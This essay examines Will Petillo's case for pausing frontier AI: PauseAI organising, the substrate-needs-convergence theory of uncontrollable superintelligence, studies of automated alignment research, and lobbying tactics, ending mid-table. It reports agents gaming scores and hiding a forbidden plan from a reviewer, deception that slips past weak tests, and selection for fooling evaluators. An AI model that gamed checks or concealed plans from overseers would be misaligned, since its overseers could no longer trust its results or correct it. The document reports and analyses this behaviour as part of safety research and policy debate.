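# Will Petillo's case for pausing or stopping frontier AI development

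## Who Will Petillo is and why he turned from technical work to campaigning

Will Petillo is a former video game programmer who campaigns for a halt to the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In May 2025 he was volunteering close to full time for PauseAI, an international organisation that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, and led the team that welcomes new members and finds work for them. PauseAI wants to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, which a few large companies build at enormous cost. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation under different leaders, as da Rui and Fournes point out in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.)

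Petillo first tried to contribute as a programmer to alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what humans want. He turned to campaigning after deciding that good technical ideas would change little while governments and markets rewarded something else.

Petillo's fullest statement of his views is Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, a podcast interview that Jacob Haimes recorded on 22 May 2025. Petillo spoke for himself rather than for PauseAI. He also writes on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI, under the username WillPetillo. His posts there include *Lenses of Control*, part of a sequence on "substrate needs convergence", the theory that self-sufficient AI would evolve towards its own expansion until Earth became uninhabitable for biological life. The sequence may not fully reflect his own beliefs, because he told one commenter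 that he was summarising arguments made elsewhere. The podcast's episode page links to his personal blog on AI, his YouTube channel and his map of the debate over existential risk from AI.

### From game programming to PauseAI

Petillo worked as a teacher, a paralegal and a semiconductor engineer before he went into game development. About 10 or 15 years before the interview, he had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created LessWrong and was among the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI. He found the subject interesting but wasn't sure the ideas were true. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made him expect the problem much sooner. He was also burning out on game development.

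Around then he saw a link to a protest in California. At first he worried that it would backfire, and he joined PauseAI's online chat server partly to argue with the organisers, who had thought about it more than he had assumed. The group was about six months old and consisted of little more than the server, Meindertsma's own projects and some moral support from everyone else. Petillo stayed as a passive member and put his effort into technical work.

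The main product was *Unity Gridworlds*, an open-source tool for building small test environments. Petillo used Unity, a popular game engine, to recreate a 2017 set of experiments from the AI company DeepMind, in which a simple agent moves around a grid that represents a dangerous situation. One experiment tests whether the agent will let people shut it down, and another tests whether it acts differently under supervision. He added a point-and-click editor so that people without specialist training could design their own experiments. Training an agent in a simple environment took as little as 5 to 15 minutes on a home computer. In his own demonstration on risk-taking, the agent found a high-reward strategy during training and then dropped it for reasons he could not identify.

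He showed the tool at a volunteer-run online AI safety conference, where he met other contributors. He worked with one of them for a while on an algorithm to turn any open-ended goal into a limited one, which the system would pursue only up to a certain point. He also began filming conversations with people whose ideas he thought deserved a wider audience, and released them as a series called "Guardians of Alignment".

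One of these guests, Vanessa Kosoy, held nearly the opposite of the view Petillo later reached. Kosoy is an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of what an agent is. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI*, she told him that successful regulation would be "only buying us time" and that someone would still have to use that time to work out the theory. She called this work the most important thing to do in practically any world. She also expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, which would leave more time for slow mathematical work than Petillo thinks there is.

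### An open-ended pause

Petillo asks for a pause on frontier development that lasts "as long as it needs to be". He contrasts it with the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for a six-month moratorium. Critics asked what anyone expected to achieve in six months, and whether safety research would catch up in that time. An open-ended pause avoids that question but raises the question of what would end it. In the interview, Petillo comes closest to an answer when he says that society should first understand and absorb the AI it already has.

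He also declines to tie the pause to a fixed amount of computing power. He remembers the 2023 letter as naming such a limit, though it drew the line at systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. He argues that any fixed number could go out of date, because a new algorithm, or more work on a model after its main training run, can raise its abilities without a bigger run. Petillo calls this a "necessary vagueness". That is reasonable for a movement, though a law or treaty would eventually need a line that inspectors can check.

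### "Downstream of policy"

The conversations with volunteers changed Petillo's mind about what the obstacle was. He did not think any of their ideas would satisfy a critic as strict as Yudkowsky, but the volunteers seemed to him to be trying to understand the problem deeply. He did not get that impression from OpenAI and its competitors. He told Into AI Safety that the companies' approach was to develop AI until it could work as an alignment researcher and then "offload the problem there", adding, "I wish that was a caricature".

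From this he concluded that policy and economic incentives decide which ideas companies build. The best idea does not matter, he argued, if its inventor cannot build it and a worse idea gets all the money. So he went to work on policy. He acknowledges that the choice also suited him, because he could no longer concentrate on code and found working with people more satisfying.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that technical ideas need favourable incentives, which is a weaker claim than the slogan. As Kosoy points out, favourable incentives also need technical ideas. A pause during which nobody learned how to align a powerful system would only postpone the danger. Petillo's choice makes most sense as a judgement that too few people were working on policy.

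That judgement depends partly on how hard alignment is. In a LessWrong discussion, Petillo used a scale on which forum members rate the difficulty of alignment up to 10. He placed the dominant approaches at 2 or 3 and said that levels 4 and 5 got modest attention at best. He wrote that humanity would not make it if the true figure were 6 or more and governance stayed as it was. Another commenter, Dakara, replied that Redwood Research, a safety group that writes papers with Anthropic, already works at level 7, since it assumes that models will scheme and deceive. So Petillo's view of the field was probably too bleak even then, at least for work outside the companies' main training.

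He makes two further complaints about the companies. The first is "safety washing", by analogy with polluters' greenwashing. He says AI companies have redefined safety as preventing whatever "gives their public relations departments a headache". Early on, that meant stopping a chatbot from using words on a forbidden list. Petillo grants that this can be real progress if it comes from a better understanding of the model, but much less so if the company has only added a filter. He objects when a company then presents success on this small problem as a reason not to worry about the large one.

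WillPetillo's other complaint, made in a LessWrong comment, is about testing. Companies fear a public backlash, so they test their models for rogue behaviour and misuse. The failures that are easiest to catch are also the least dangerous, so weak tests remove clumsy models and let through cautious, intelligent ones. Each extra round of the same kind of testing leaves a more dangerous set of models. The public sees only the models that pass, until there is a failure that nobody can contain.

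Suppose 100 models would misbehave, 90 of them crudely and 10 with skill. A test that catches all the crude ones raises the share of skilled deceivers among those left from 10% to 100%, but there are still only 10 of them. The testing does harm only indirectly, through lost warnings and false confidence. Petillo also assumes, without offering evidence, that the link between danger and difficulty of detection "continues indefinitely", though better tests could break it.

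### Can AI do the alignment research?

Petillo was giving an impression when he dismissed the companies' plan in 2025, and he cited no results. Carlsmith makes a serious argument for the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, pointing out that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. Anthropic has since begun to try it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

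The most detailed test came in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and then saw the model's score, which a separate program calculated. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

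On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A value of 1 means a perfect result, and 0 means no change. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

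The agents beat human researchers, but the conditions favoured the agents, which makes the result less impressive. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method won on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception it closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 20% for the humans. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. Cost may matter more, since an agent took about $4 an hour to run, and the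 researchers received $150.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the plan Petillo described, in which one generation of AI aligns the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, this early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had the full training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples. However, it was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

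These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies are simply putting the problem off. Current AI can do useful alignment research when people have already identified the fault and built a way to measure it. Petillo's worry about weak tests applies in all other cases. Chen and colleagues concede that agents have no target to work toward when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. However, the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, so we can infer little from this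 rate about what a more determined agent could hide.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues take the problem of measurement further by asking what could go wrong even if an AI researcher doesn't sabotage its work. Much alignment research consists of judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a body of evidence shows that the next model is safe. Agents that share training data and internal weights will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten studies depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. A company that confused the two cases could release a misaligned system while believing it safe. The paper acknowledges that human researchers share biases too, so this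 is partly a problem for all alignment research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some direct evidence on how well models make such judgements. Baig and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers, who had discussed their disagreements and kept only the verdicts they felt strongly about. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals are good, and one reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a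 considered opinion. Even so, the model did poorly at a skill the plan would need.

Outside the big companies, the research group Arcadia Impact has had mixed results with automated research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled code changes, which often gave the group's researchers wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and nobody could predict when. In *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), the group reports that the system it built to speed up its own work did not do so, although it was useful for collecting examples of failure. These results are weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI can do with their own software, because they come from one small group.

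How much this helps Petillo depends on how much time there is. Carlsmith's case for automation is strongest if powerful AI is coming soon and nobody slows it down, because human researchers could not finish the work in time. A long pause would remove much of that pressure and let people check the agents' output at their own speed. The companies would use the same tools either way, but without a pause they would have to trust them much sooner.

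## Why an aligned superintelligence might not stay safe

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo asks whether an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would stay safe if alignment research succeeded in giving it goals that fit what humans want. The post summarises substrate needs convergence (SNC), the evolutionary theory behind his LessWrong sequence.

The theory comes from Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, and Ellen helped edit the post to check that Petillo had understood it. Petillo argues only that SNC is plausible and declines to say whether it is true, although he says he became less sceptical as he came to understand it. Some of the researchers behind the theory call it provable.

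In the post, an ASI is an AI that can shape world events and maintain itself, with intelligence near the theoretical limit. Self-maintenance matters most here because *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's sequence, limits the theory to AI that can form "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems". No AI today could keep its own power stations and chip factories running without people. The "substrate" is the physical material a system is made of, silicon for machines and carbon for living things.

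### The nine steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every system, including an ASI, has fundamental limits on how fully it can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that changes itself, by repair, upgrade or replication, will have effects that even the ASI cannot foresee.
3. Among these effects, some newly learned or newly built subsystems will eventually act in more growth-oriented ways than the ASI intended.
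4. Evolutionary selection favours those subsystems over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against this pressure takes strictly more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, goals and subsystems that serve their own needs with maximum efficiency replace the rest in growing proportion.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life have fundamentally incompatible physical needs.
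8. Self-sustaining artificial systems will outcompete biological life.
9. An ASI will therefore give in to the pressure to expand and, in the long run, destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its engineers gave it.

Steps 1 and 2 are easy to accept. Sensors pick up noise, and every model of the world leaves things out. For step 3, Petillo lists sources of variation: cosmic rays that flip bits, code that the system learns from its inputs, changes in hardware, and old components connected in new ways. He compares the result to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but a few resist it and kill the host. He sets aside whether an ASI would police its parts better than a body does, because he says that question is about how likely SNC is.

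The analogy also explains how evolution could act on a single ASI with no rivals. SNC treats the ASI as a population of components that compete with each other.

Petillo calls step 4 uncontroversial once there is variation to select from, but *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that it needs more than variation. In Harris's model, each AI designs its own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so fitness (here, the share of computing power a program's descendants get) need not rise over time and can fall towards zero. Fitness climbs to the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of copies like itself. Harris also finds that if fooling human evaluators adds to a program's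 fitness, evolution selects for deception along with ability. So harmful selection can happen before any AI is self-sufficient, but its strength depends on what people reward. SNC concerns a later period, when people no longer control the resources.

The post gives little support for the last steps. For step 7, Petillo points out that factories make silicon wafers at temperatures and with chemicals that would kill a person. That shows a conflict only where machines and people share the same space. An ASI might leave a few places alone because they were not worth taking. Petillo replies that sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits forever, but his theory predicts the loss of *all* biological life, so its defenders carry at least as much of the burden of proof. For step 8, he says only that others have argued elsewhere that it is likely.

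### Step 5: is enough control possible?

Most of the disagreement is about step 5. Petillo calls a proof of it "beyond the scope of this post" and offers an intuition about prediction instead.

The atoms in a sealed container of gas move chaotically, yet the ideal gas law gives the pressure accurately because their movements average out. A computer can easily simulate three bodies orbiting one another, but any small error in their starting positions grows exponentially, and the simulation soon stops matching their real motion. If the error doubled every day, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten days of good predictions. Petillo asks which of these two systems the world resembles. If it is more like the three bodies, greater intelligence helps an ASI much less than one would expect.

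However, people can sometimes control a system that they can't predict. For example, space agencies keep telescopes near a point in the combined gravity of the Sun and Earth where any small drift grows. They measure the drift and fire the thrusters every few weeks to correct it. They don't need to know where the telescope would be in ten years without these corrections.

Ellen does take feedback into account. *The Control Problem* argues that an AI must detect and model its own effects with finite hardware, while the world it acts on is more complex and can never be fully measured. This is true, but the telescope's operators cannot measure everything either. An ASI would lose control only if the effects it missed were dangerous and grew faster than it could correct them. According to step 5, this must happen, but the gas and the orbiting bodies show only that it could.

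In a later post, Petillo uses the images of a robot, a puppet-master and a psychohistorian to explain why he thinks people underrate the problem. Someone who pictures a powerful AI as a very clever robot may expect it to avoid a fight and fly off into space. A puppet-master, which runs swarms of machines and factories like units in a strategy game, would see the Earth as a resource to use. It has only outside enemies to fear, because its own machines obey. The psychohistorian comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, where Hari Seldon uses mathematics to predict the course of history and steers it with small nudges. The chaos averages out in the novels, but SNC holds that in reality the nudges would be too weak and harder shoves would have even more unintended effects. According to the theory, any self-sufficient AI is in the psychohistorian's position.

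One reader objected that chaos comes in degrees and that an ASI would be much closer to the puppet-master. Petillo called this "a valid crux". This is a large concession, because a theory that control is impossible requires chaos to prevent it in every case.

He later reduced the dispute to a formula:

y = x^a − x^b

Here y is the AI's impact on the world (positive is good) and x is its capability. The AI's control system is the part that regulates its components and their effects. The exponent a is the rate at which the control system's power grows, and b is the rate at which the amount it has to control grows. The values below are invented.

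| Capability (x) | Impact if a = 1 and b = 2 | Impact if a = 2 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |

In the middle column, the AI does good while it is weak and harm once it is strong, so early success would be poor evidence of later safety. In the right-hand column, the exponents are swapped, so early trouble is followed by success. The formula clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it.

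Petillo adds a second premise, that an AI with x below 1 is too weak to avert disaster, for example by preventing others from building a dangerous AI. But the curve crosses zero at 1 only because 1 to any power is 1. If control started out 100 times stronger, so that y = 100x − x², the impact would stay positive until x reached 100. Such an AI might do a lot of good before it had to stop. Petillo regards both premises as factual questions and admits that the control theory he had read on them was too complex for him to follow.

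### Objections and replies

Engineers already run very complicated systems with low failure rates by adding backups and leaving a margin of safety, so that small errors cancel out. One commenter expected an ASI to do this better than any human.

Petillo answers in *Lenses of Control* that this covers only one kind of error. Aircraft engineers have become very good at preventing crashes, but they have put much less effort into steering the effects of jets on society, including the military uses that shaped later aircraft. The plough produced more food, but it also helped bring about dense populations, powerful elites and large-scale war, and a backup plough would not have prevented these effects because the original was working.

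So redundancy is not a complete answer. But people sometimes correct this second kind of error. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, decades after industry had adopted them for good reasons. Petillo's argument requires that an ASI's side effects would outpace any such correction, and his examples don't show that they would.

Dakara, the most persistent critic in the comments, argued that an aligned ASI would foresee the problem and could respond by no longer modifying itself, merging its subsystems, or helping humanity for 20 years and then destroying itself. Petillo asked at what point such a system would stop being an ASI, since it needs learning and self-repair to cope with a changing world. This reply is weak because Dakara was happy not to call the system an ASI as long as the outcome was good.

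Petillo's better reply is that if one AI holds itself back, competition will lead somebody else to build one that doesn't, and the safe one will no longer matter. To prevent that, the restrained AI would have to act on a scale that brings back the control problem. Timing matters too. An ASI still inside a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators to stop, but one that already ran much of the world could make things worse by shutting down, because the components hardest to switch off would remain.

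The reply about competition works only if nobody can restrain the other developers, but Petillo campaigns for such restraint. A world that could enforce a ban on ASI might also be able to allow a limited system and ban the rest, in which case the reply would not refute Dakara's proposal.

Dakara also proposed defence in layers. If an ASI built 100 layers of security and one went wrong, the other 99 would report it and the ASI would replace it. A harmful variant would have to defeat all of them at once, which is not how evolution usually works. The strength of this argument depends on whether the layers fail independently. If they all shared a blind spot, as Bowkis and colleagues worry automated studies might, 100 layers might protect little better than one. Petillo granted that an ASI could build impressive security and agreed that the relative strength of the two forces was a crux that people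 should investigate rather than assume away. Dakara accepted this, and the discussion ended without either of them showing whether the defences would hold.

Finally, humans cannot foresee all the consequences of their actions either, and they too face pressure to grow on a finite planet. If SNC were sound, it might seem to prove that humanity will destroy itself without any help from AI. Petillo replies that people depend on the living world and suffer when they damage it. This pulls them back towards balance, and a self-sufficient AI would feel no such pull. I find no flaw in the contrast itself, but it

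 shows only that humans have one restraint that an AI would lack. Dakara pointed out that an ASI would have restraints of its own, namely its values and its security systems. For SNC to count against building an ASI, those would have to be too weak while humanity's dependence on nature was strong enough.

### Formal work since 2025

The theory's supporters have not published a proof of step 5 that others can check. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a project description from Ellen and Landry's circle, acknowledges that nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation that proves the claim from sound premises. In June 2025 Landry was among the researchers invited to a three-day meeting at the University of Louisville, which the organisers announced in *Limits to Control Workshop*. The reading list on HΩ's page of the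 same name included Petillo's essay and two "forthcoming" papers, on control limits and on a logical framework.

In the discussion with Dakara, Landry relied on the mathematical result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property. That rules out a universal test for alignment. Engineers could still prove something about a particular program they designed with the proof in mind, although this is much harder if the program keeps learning.

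The most useful formal work for judging SNC concerns dependence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing families of AI systems that share the same technology and can therefore all fail together. An "aligned" system spends part of its resources on helping humans, which slows its reproduction. After a failure, humans restore the systems that helped them. Natural selection can therefore favour helping humans as a form of insurance, even though no system plans ahead.

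If humans identify the helpful systems perfectly and offer nothing except restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (h_A/h_H)

with f kept between 0 and 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation of AI, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. The last ratio compares the AI's ability to restore itself with the humans' ability to restore it. Take p = 0.02, which Lo and Zhao use in an illustration, and an invented cost of c = 0.05. If the AI cannot restore itself at all, f is 0.4. If it has a fifth of the humans' capacity, f falls to about 0.2, and at roughly 41% it reaches zero.

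This supports Petillo's point that an AI's dependence on people can protect them, and that the protection can vanish as the AI becomes self-sufficient. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment imposed by human control may erode once the control ends. But their model allows an exception that SNC does not. If humans reward helpful systems enough in normal times to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours full alignment, no matter how well the AI can restore itself. This exception may matter most while AI still depends on people, since it is hard to see what they could offer a machine ecosystem that needed nothing from them. The model also does not address step 5, because it does not include an ASI that tries to suppress harmful variants among its own parts.

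*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) has a result that looks closer to step 5. According to its theorem, a society of AI agents cannot have continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety all at once. Isolated agents develop blind spots, and their values drift away from human ones. In experiments on two closed systems and on Moltbook, an open-ended community of AI agents, safety eroded as the theory predicted. But the result depends on isolation, while SNC is about an AI that interacts with the whole world. The paper also suggests remedies that would be pointless if step 5 were true, namely outside oversight or new mechanisms that preserve safety.

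Other papers deny that anyone can guarantee safety. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) offers several impossibility theorems, including one that optimising for capability works against safety. If that held for every system, b would exceed a in Petillo's formula. But the paper's boldest conclusion, that no AI can be a "safety-critical" system, depends partly on defining AI as technology for domains where nobody can list all the cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more moderately that general guarantees are unavailable and that agents trained for alignment can still do harm collectively. It recommends investing in harm reduction and more resilient institutions. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, but it is far from establishing SNC's claim that disaster is certain.

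### What SNC would mean for a pause

Petillo argues that the right policy depends on how hard it is to make ASI safe. If ASI will be safe by default, governments should leave the market alone. If safety is difficult but achievable, people should search hard for solutions, make sure developers use them, and perhaps slow AI development to gain time. If safety is impossible or unreasonably difficult, the world should stop progress towards ASI altogether.

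The rule doesn't cover the actual situation, in which nobody knows which case applies. *Lenses of Control* places the burden of proof there on developers, who would have to show that a system is safe before building it. That is a sensible default when the possible harm is extinction, and it doesn't require anyone to believe SNC.

SNC would affect how long a pause lasts. An open-ended pause could end once researchers knew how to build ASI safely, but if step 5 is true, they will never be able to make self-sufficient AI safe. Petillo's essay therefore describes limits that regulators might relax slightly as knowledge improves, but that are meant to mark a permanent boundary. Weaker AI could remain legal. Whether governments could enforce that boundary permanently is a separate and harder problem.

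Petillo's case for stopping now does not depend on SNC. The theory starts from the generous assumption that developers have already built an AI that cares about people, and Petillo thinks they are nowhere near doing so. He described the debate over SNC as one about whether alignment is a 9 or a 10 on the ten-point scale of difficulty, well past the point where he expects current methods to fail, and he would shut development down in either case. He offers no measurement to support a figure that high. The repairs that Chen and colleagues' agents made to small models are some evidence about the lower part of the scale, but almost none about a system that has to maintain itself for centuries.

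## Why he wants public pressure and new law

Only governments could shut development down, and Petillo thinks few politicians will try until voters push them. In *Explaining the Joke*, a post from April 2025, he describes public mobilisation as the step that comes before policy. He says many of the politicians who meet PauseAI's lobbyists already agree with the group in private, but want to know that their constituents will back them if they take the lead.

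### The inside game and the outside game

Petillo told Into AI Safety that he sorts a campaign's work into three kinds. The inside game is lobbying, or persuading people who hold power. The outside game is everything that reaches the public, from leaflets and videos to protests. Organisation, which includes settling disagreements and handling logistics, connects the two and takes up most of his time.

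Petillo thinks lobbying and movement-building each fail without the other. Lobbyists with no movement behind them collect promises that lead to nothing, as he says happened to some environmental groups. A movement without lobbyists has "a bit of a pyramid scheme effect", because activists recruit activists to recruit more activists and no law changes. When the two work together, public support gives the lobbyists leverage, and the small concessions they win show volunteers that the effort is worthwhile.

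Petillo also warns against judging lobbying by the standards of public protest, or the reverse. He thinks a lobbyist can sensibly ask for a small step, but a speaker at a rally should not pretend that the small step is the goal. So he sees no contradiction in demanding a global halt in public while lobbying for a reporting rule.

*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes an event that included sign-making, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. Local organisers also shared tactics such as outreach at festivals and repeated follow-ups with representatives. Petillo's own efforts in Portland were modest. He handed out flyers, led a discussion at the library and signed up students at a college internship fair, hoping to train them to meet their state legislators. PauseAI was holding fewer protests by then because a protest by five people no longer made the news. Recruiting was also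 slow, and only about 5% of the new members who had ticked a box offering help replied to Petillo's first message.

### Ten letters

Petillo believes it takes surprisingly little pressure to move a politician. A Washington lobbyist he calls Felix asked sympathetic politicians what it would take for them to lead on AI. One said they would shift their position if they got ten letters in a week from their district asking to slow AI down. A state legislator gave Petillo a similar number, and in *Explaining the Joke* Petillo puts the number at "5-10".

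He explains that few people write, so a politician assumes each letter represents the views of many others. The letter should make the request clear and show that the writer cares, ideally with a personal story. It doesn't have to be well argued, and a paragraph or two is enough. A one-click form letter shows much less concern. A petition can still help if a lobbyist brings the signers' names and zip codes.

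One lobbyist's report and one conversation are weak evidence, and Petillo says the first politician made no specific promise. Asking for letters is also an easy way to end a meeting without agreeing to anything.

Research on constituent contact supports the weaker claim that contact can change legislators' votes. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole chose at random which Michigan legislators would get calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points. Bergan had earlier found that emails to New Hampshire legislators increased support for a smoke-free workplace bill. But voting for an anti-bullying bill is far easier for a politician than leading a fight against some of the richest companies in the world.

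Ten letters would also matter only while letters about AI were rare. If thousands of people wrote, each letter would matter less, and the companies could organise letters of their own. The claim would be easy to test, since ten letters to each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives is only 4,350. Campaigners could write to a random half of the members and compare what the two halves did.

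PauseAI's leaders make the same general argument without the figure of ten letters. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a Brussels conference but asked for more public support. They think representatives judge a campaign by how many people write and how committed those people seem. When a reader brought up the "Fable ban", a one-off ban by the executive, Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without a constituency. He now makes a narrower claim, which is easier to defend than the one about ten letters, that a lasting international restriction on a powerful industry needs a constituency because one leader can impose a ban overnight and another can undo it.

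### Why not wait for a disaster?

Petillo argued against his own side in *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an April Fool's joke. He wrote that visible disasters turn the public against a technology more powerfully than anything else, so perhaps PauseAI and e/acc (effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development) were each working against their own aims.

Petillo argues against waiting for a disaster, because people will fit it into whatever story they already believe. He thinks American liberals tend to see AI as overhyped but harmful in the hands of greedy companies, while conservatives see a race the country must win against China. Neither story treats AI as dangerous in itself. He also argues that delay would let the industry entrench itself, as the fossil fuel industry did. PauseAI therefore tries to "carve out the riverbed in preparation for the coming flood".

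Something like a flood came in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fournes told supporters to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and policymakers, and wrote that cold calls offering a briefing had a surprisingly good chance of success. It began with an event inside a company, which fits the joke better than the reply. PauseAI already had volunteers and a demand ready, but nobody has shown how much difference that made.

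### Experts and ChatGPT users

New volunteers sometimes hesitate to speak out because they are not machine learning experts. Petillo tells them that anyone AI affects may have an opinion about it. He compares a non-expert's understanding to a blurred picture of two people shaking hands. A sharper version will probably show the same handshake, but it might reveal that one of them is holding a knife behind their back. Petillo thinks an expert who can see the knife should point it out and explain why it matters. He considers it gatekeeping to dismiss the viewer's whole impression only because a cloud in the background is wispy rather than fluffy.

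This puts the burden in the right place, but it assumes that a layperson will recognise the knife once somebody points to it. AI experts disagree about whether there is a knife. Campaigners who argue that AI could cause extinction are themselves claiming that there is a hidden knife, so they depend on expertise as much as their critics do. Petillo's argument is stronger on questions of value, such as how much risk the public should have to accept.

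Petillo wants to change the incentives that companies face, and he doesn't think people are bad for using ChatGPT. One person who quits will not noticeably slow development, and shaming people who keep using it could start a culture war. He thinks it is consistent to use a technology while believing that it should not exist, just as a driver can support a fuel tax. An organised boycott differs from one person quitting because its purpose is to change a company's incentives.

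### A broad coalition

PauseAI's members disagree about a lot. Some are optimistic about technology other than AI, while others think technology has been damaging society for years. Conservative members worry about national security and tech companies' power over culture, while liberal members worry about bias and the environment. Petillo fears extinction, but some members don't believe in that risk and joined because of harms they could already see.

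His reasons for keeping them together are partly practical. He estimates that between a quarter and a half of the people he meets while flyering are open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, and most of the others pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. He also wants to avoid what happened to environmentalism. He says it had support in both American parties until activists concentrated on Democrats and the oil lobby on Republicans, which limited what it could achieve.

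He also thinks these worries have a common source, because in each case ordinary people lose control over their lives to corporations or machines.

Haimes, the interviewer, doubted that a frontier pause would help with all of them. Social media recommendation algorithms would keep running, and so would military targeting systems that don't use language models. Petillo replied that frontier development is the largest source of problems nobody has foreseen. He added that a movement can unite around stopping it, whereas its members would argue endlessly about which existing uses to ban. That is a good reason to have a single demand, but a pause would do little for someone who joined because of today's deepfakes.

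One critic in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* feared that such a coalition might drift into fighting image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or backing rules that strengthen the largest companies. PauseAI's leaders share some of this concern. Da Rui and Fournes want to reach people across the political spectrum but keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling, and PauseAI can withdraw its name from a chapter that strays. Humans in Control (2026), a separate group that Vael Gates founded that January, combines the causes more openly. It campaigns on jobs, liability for harm and loss of control, and hopes to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 election.

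### Disruptive protest

PauseAI keeps its protests legal because it wants to be open to people who would not join a group that breaks the law. Petillo still thinks most critics of disruptive protest have missed its logic, which he takes from Roger Hallam of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

When activists throw soup in a gallery, many onlookers say they support the cause but can't stand the methods. Hallam cares only about their support for the cause. The few who admire the action are the most likely to join, and he values a committed recruit more than a passive supporter. The movement then keeps growing if the authorities ignore it, and gains sympathy if they overreact. Hallam assumes that ordinary democratic persuasion is too weak or too corrupted to bring change in time.

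Petillo disagrees most with the way Hallam sets disruption against gradual reform. He thinks moderates get the results, but only within limits that radicals define, so the two should learn to cooperate. But he complained in a comment on a post in favour of barricading AI companies that it left readers to work out the value of disruption for themselves. He asked for a plan showing how the tactics of Stop AI, a separate protest group, would produce the promised benefits.

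A reader of *Explaining the Joke* countered with a study called *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*. In its first experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group whose members either marched peacefully or broke the law, for example by breaking into an animal testing facility.

| Protest | Support for the movement | Identification with it |
|---|---|---|
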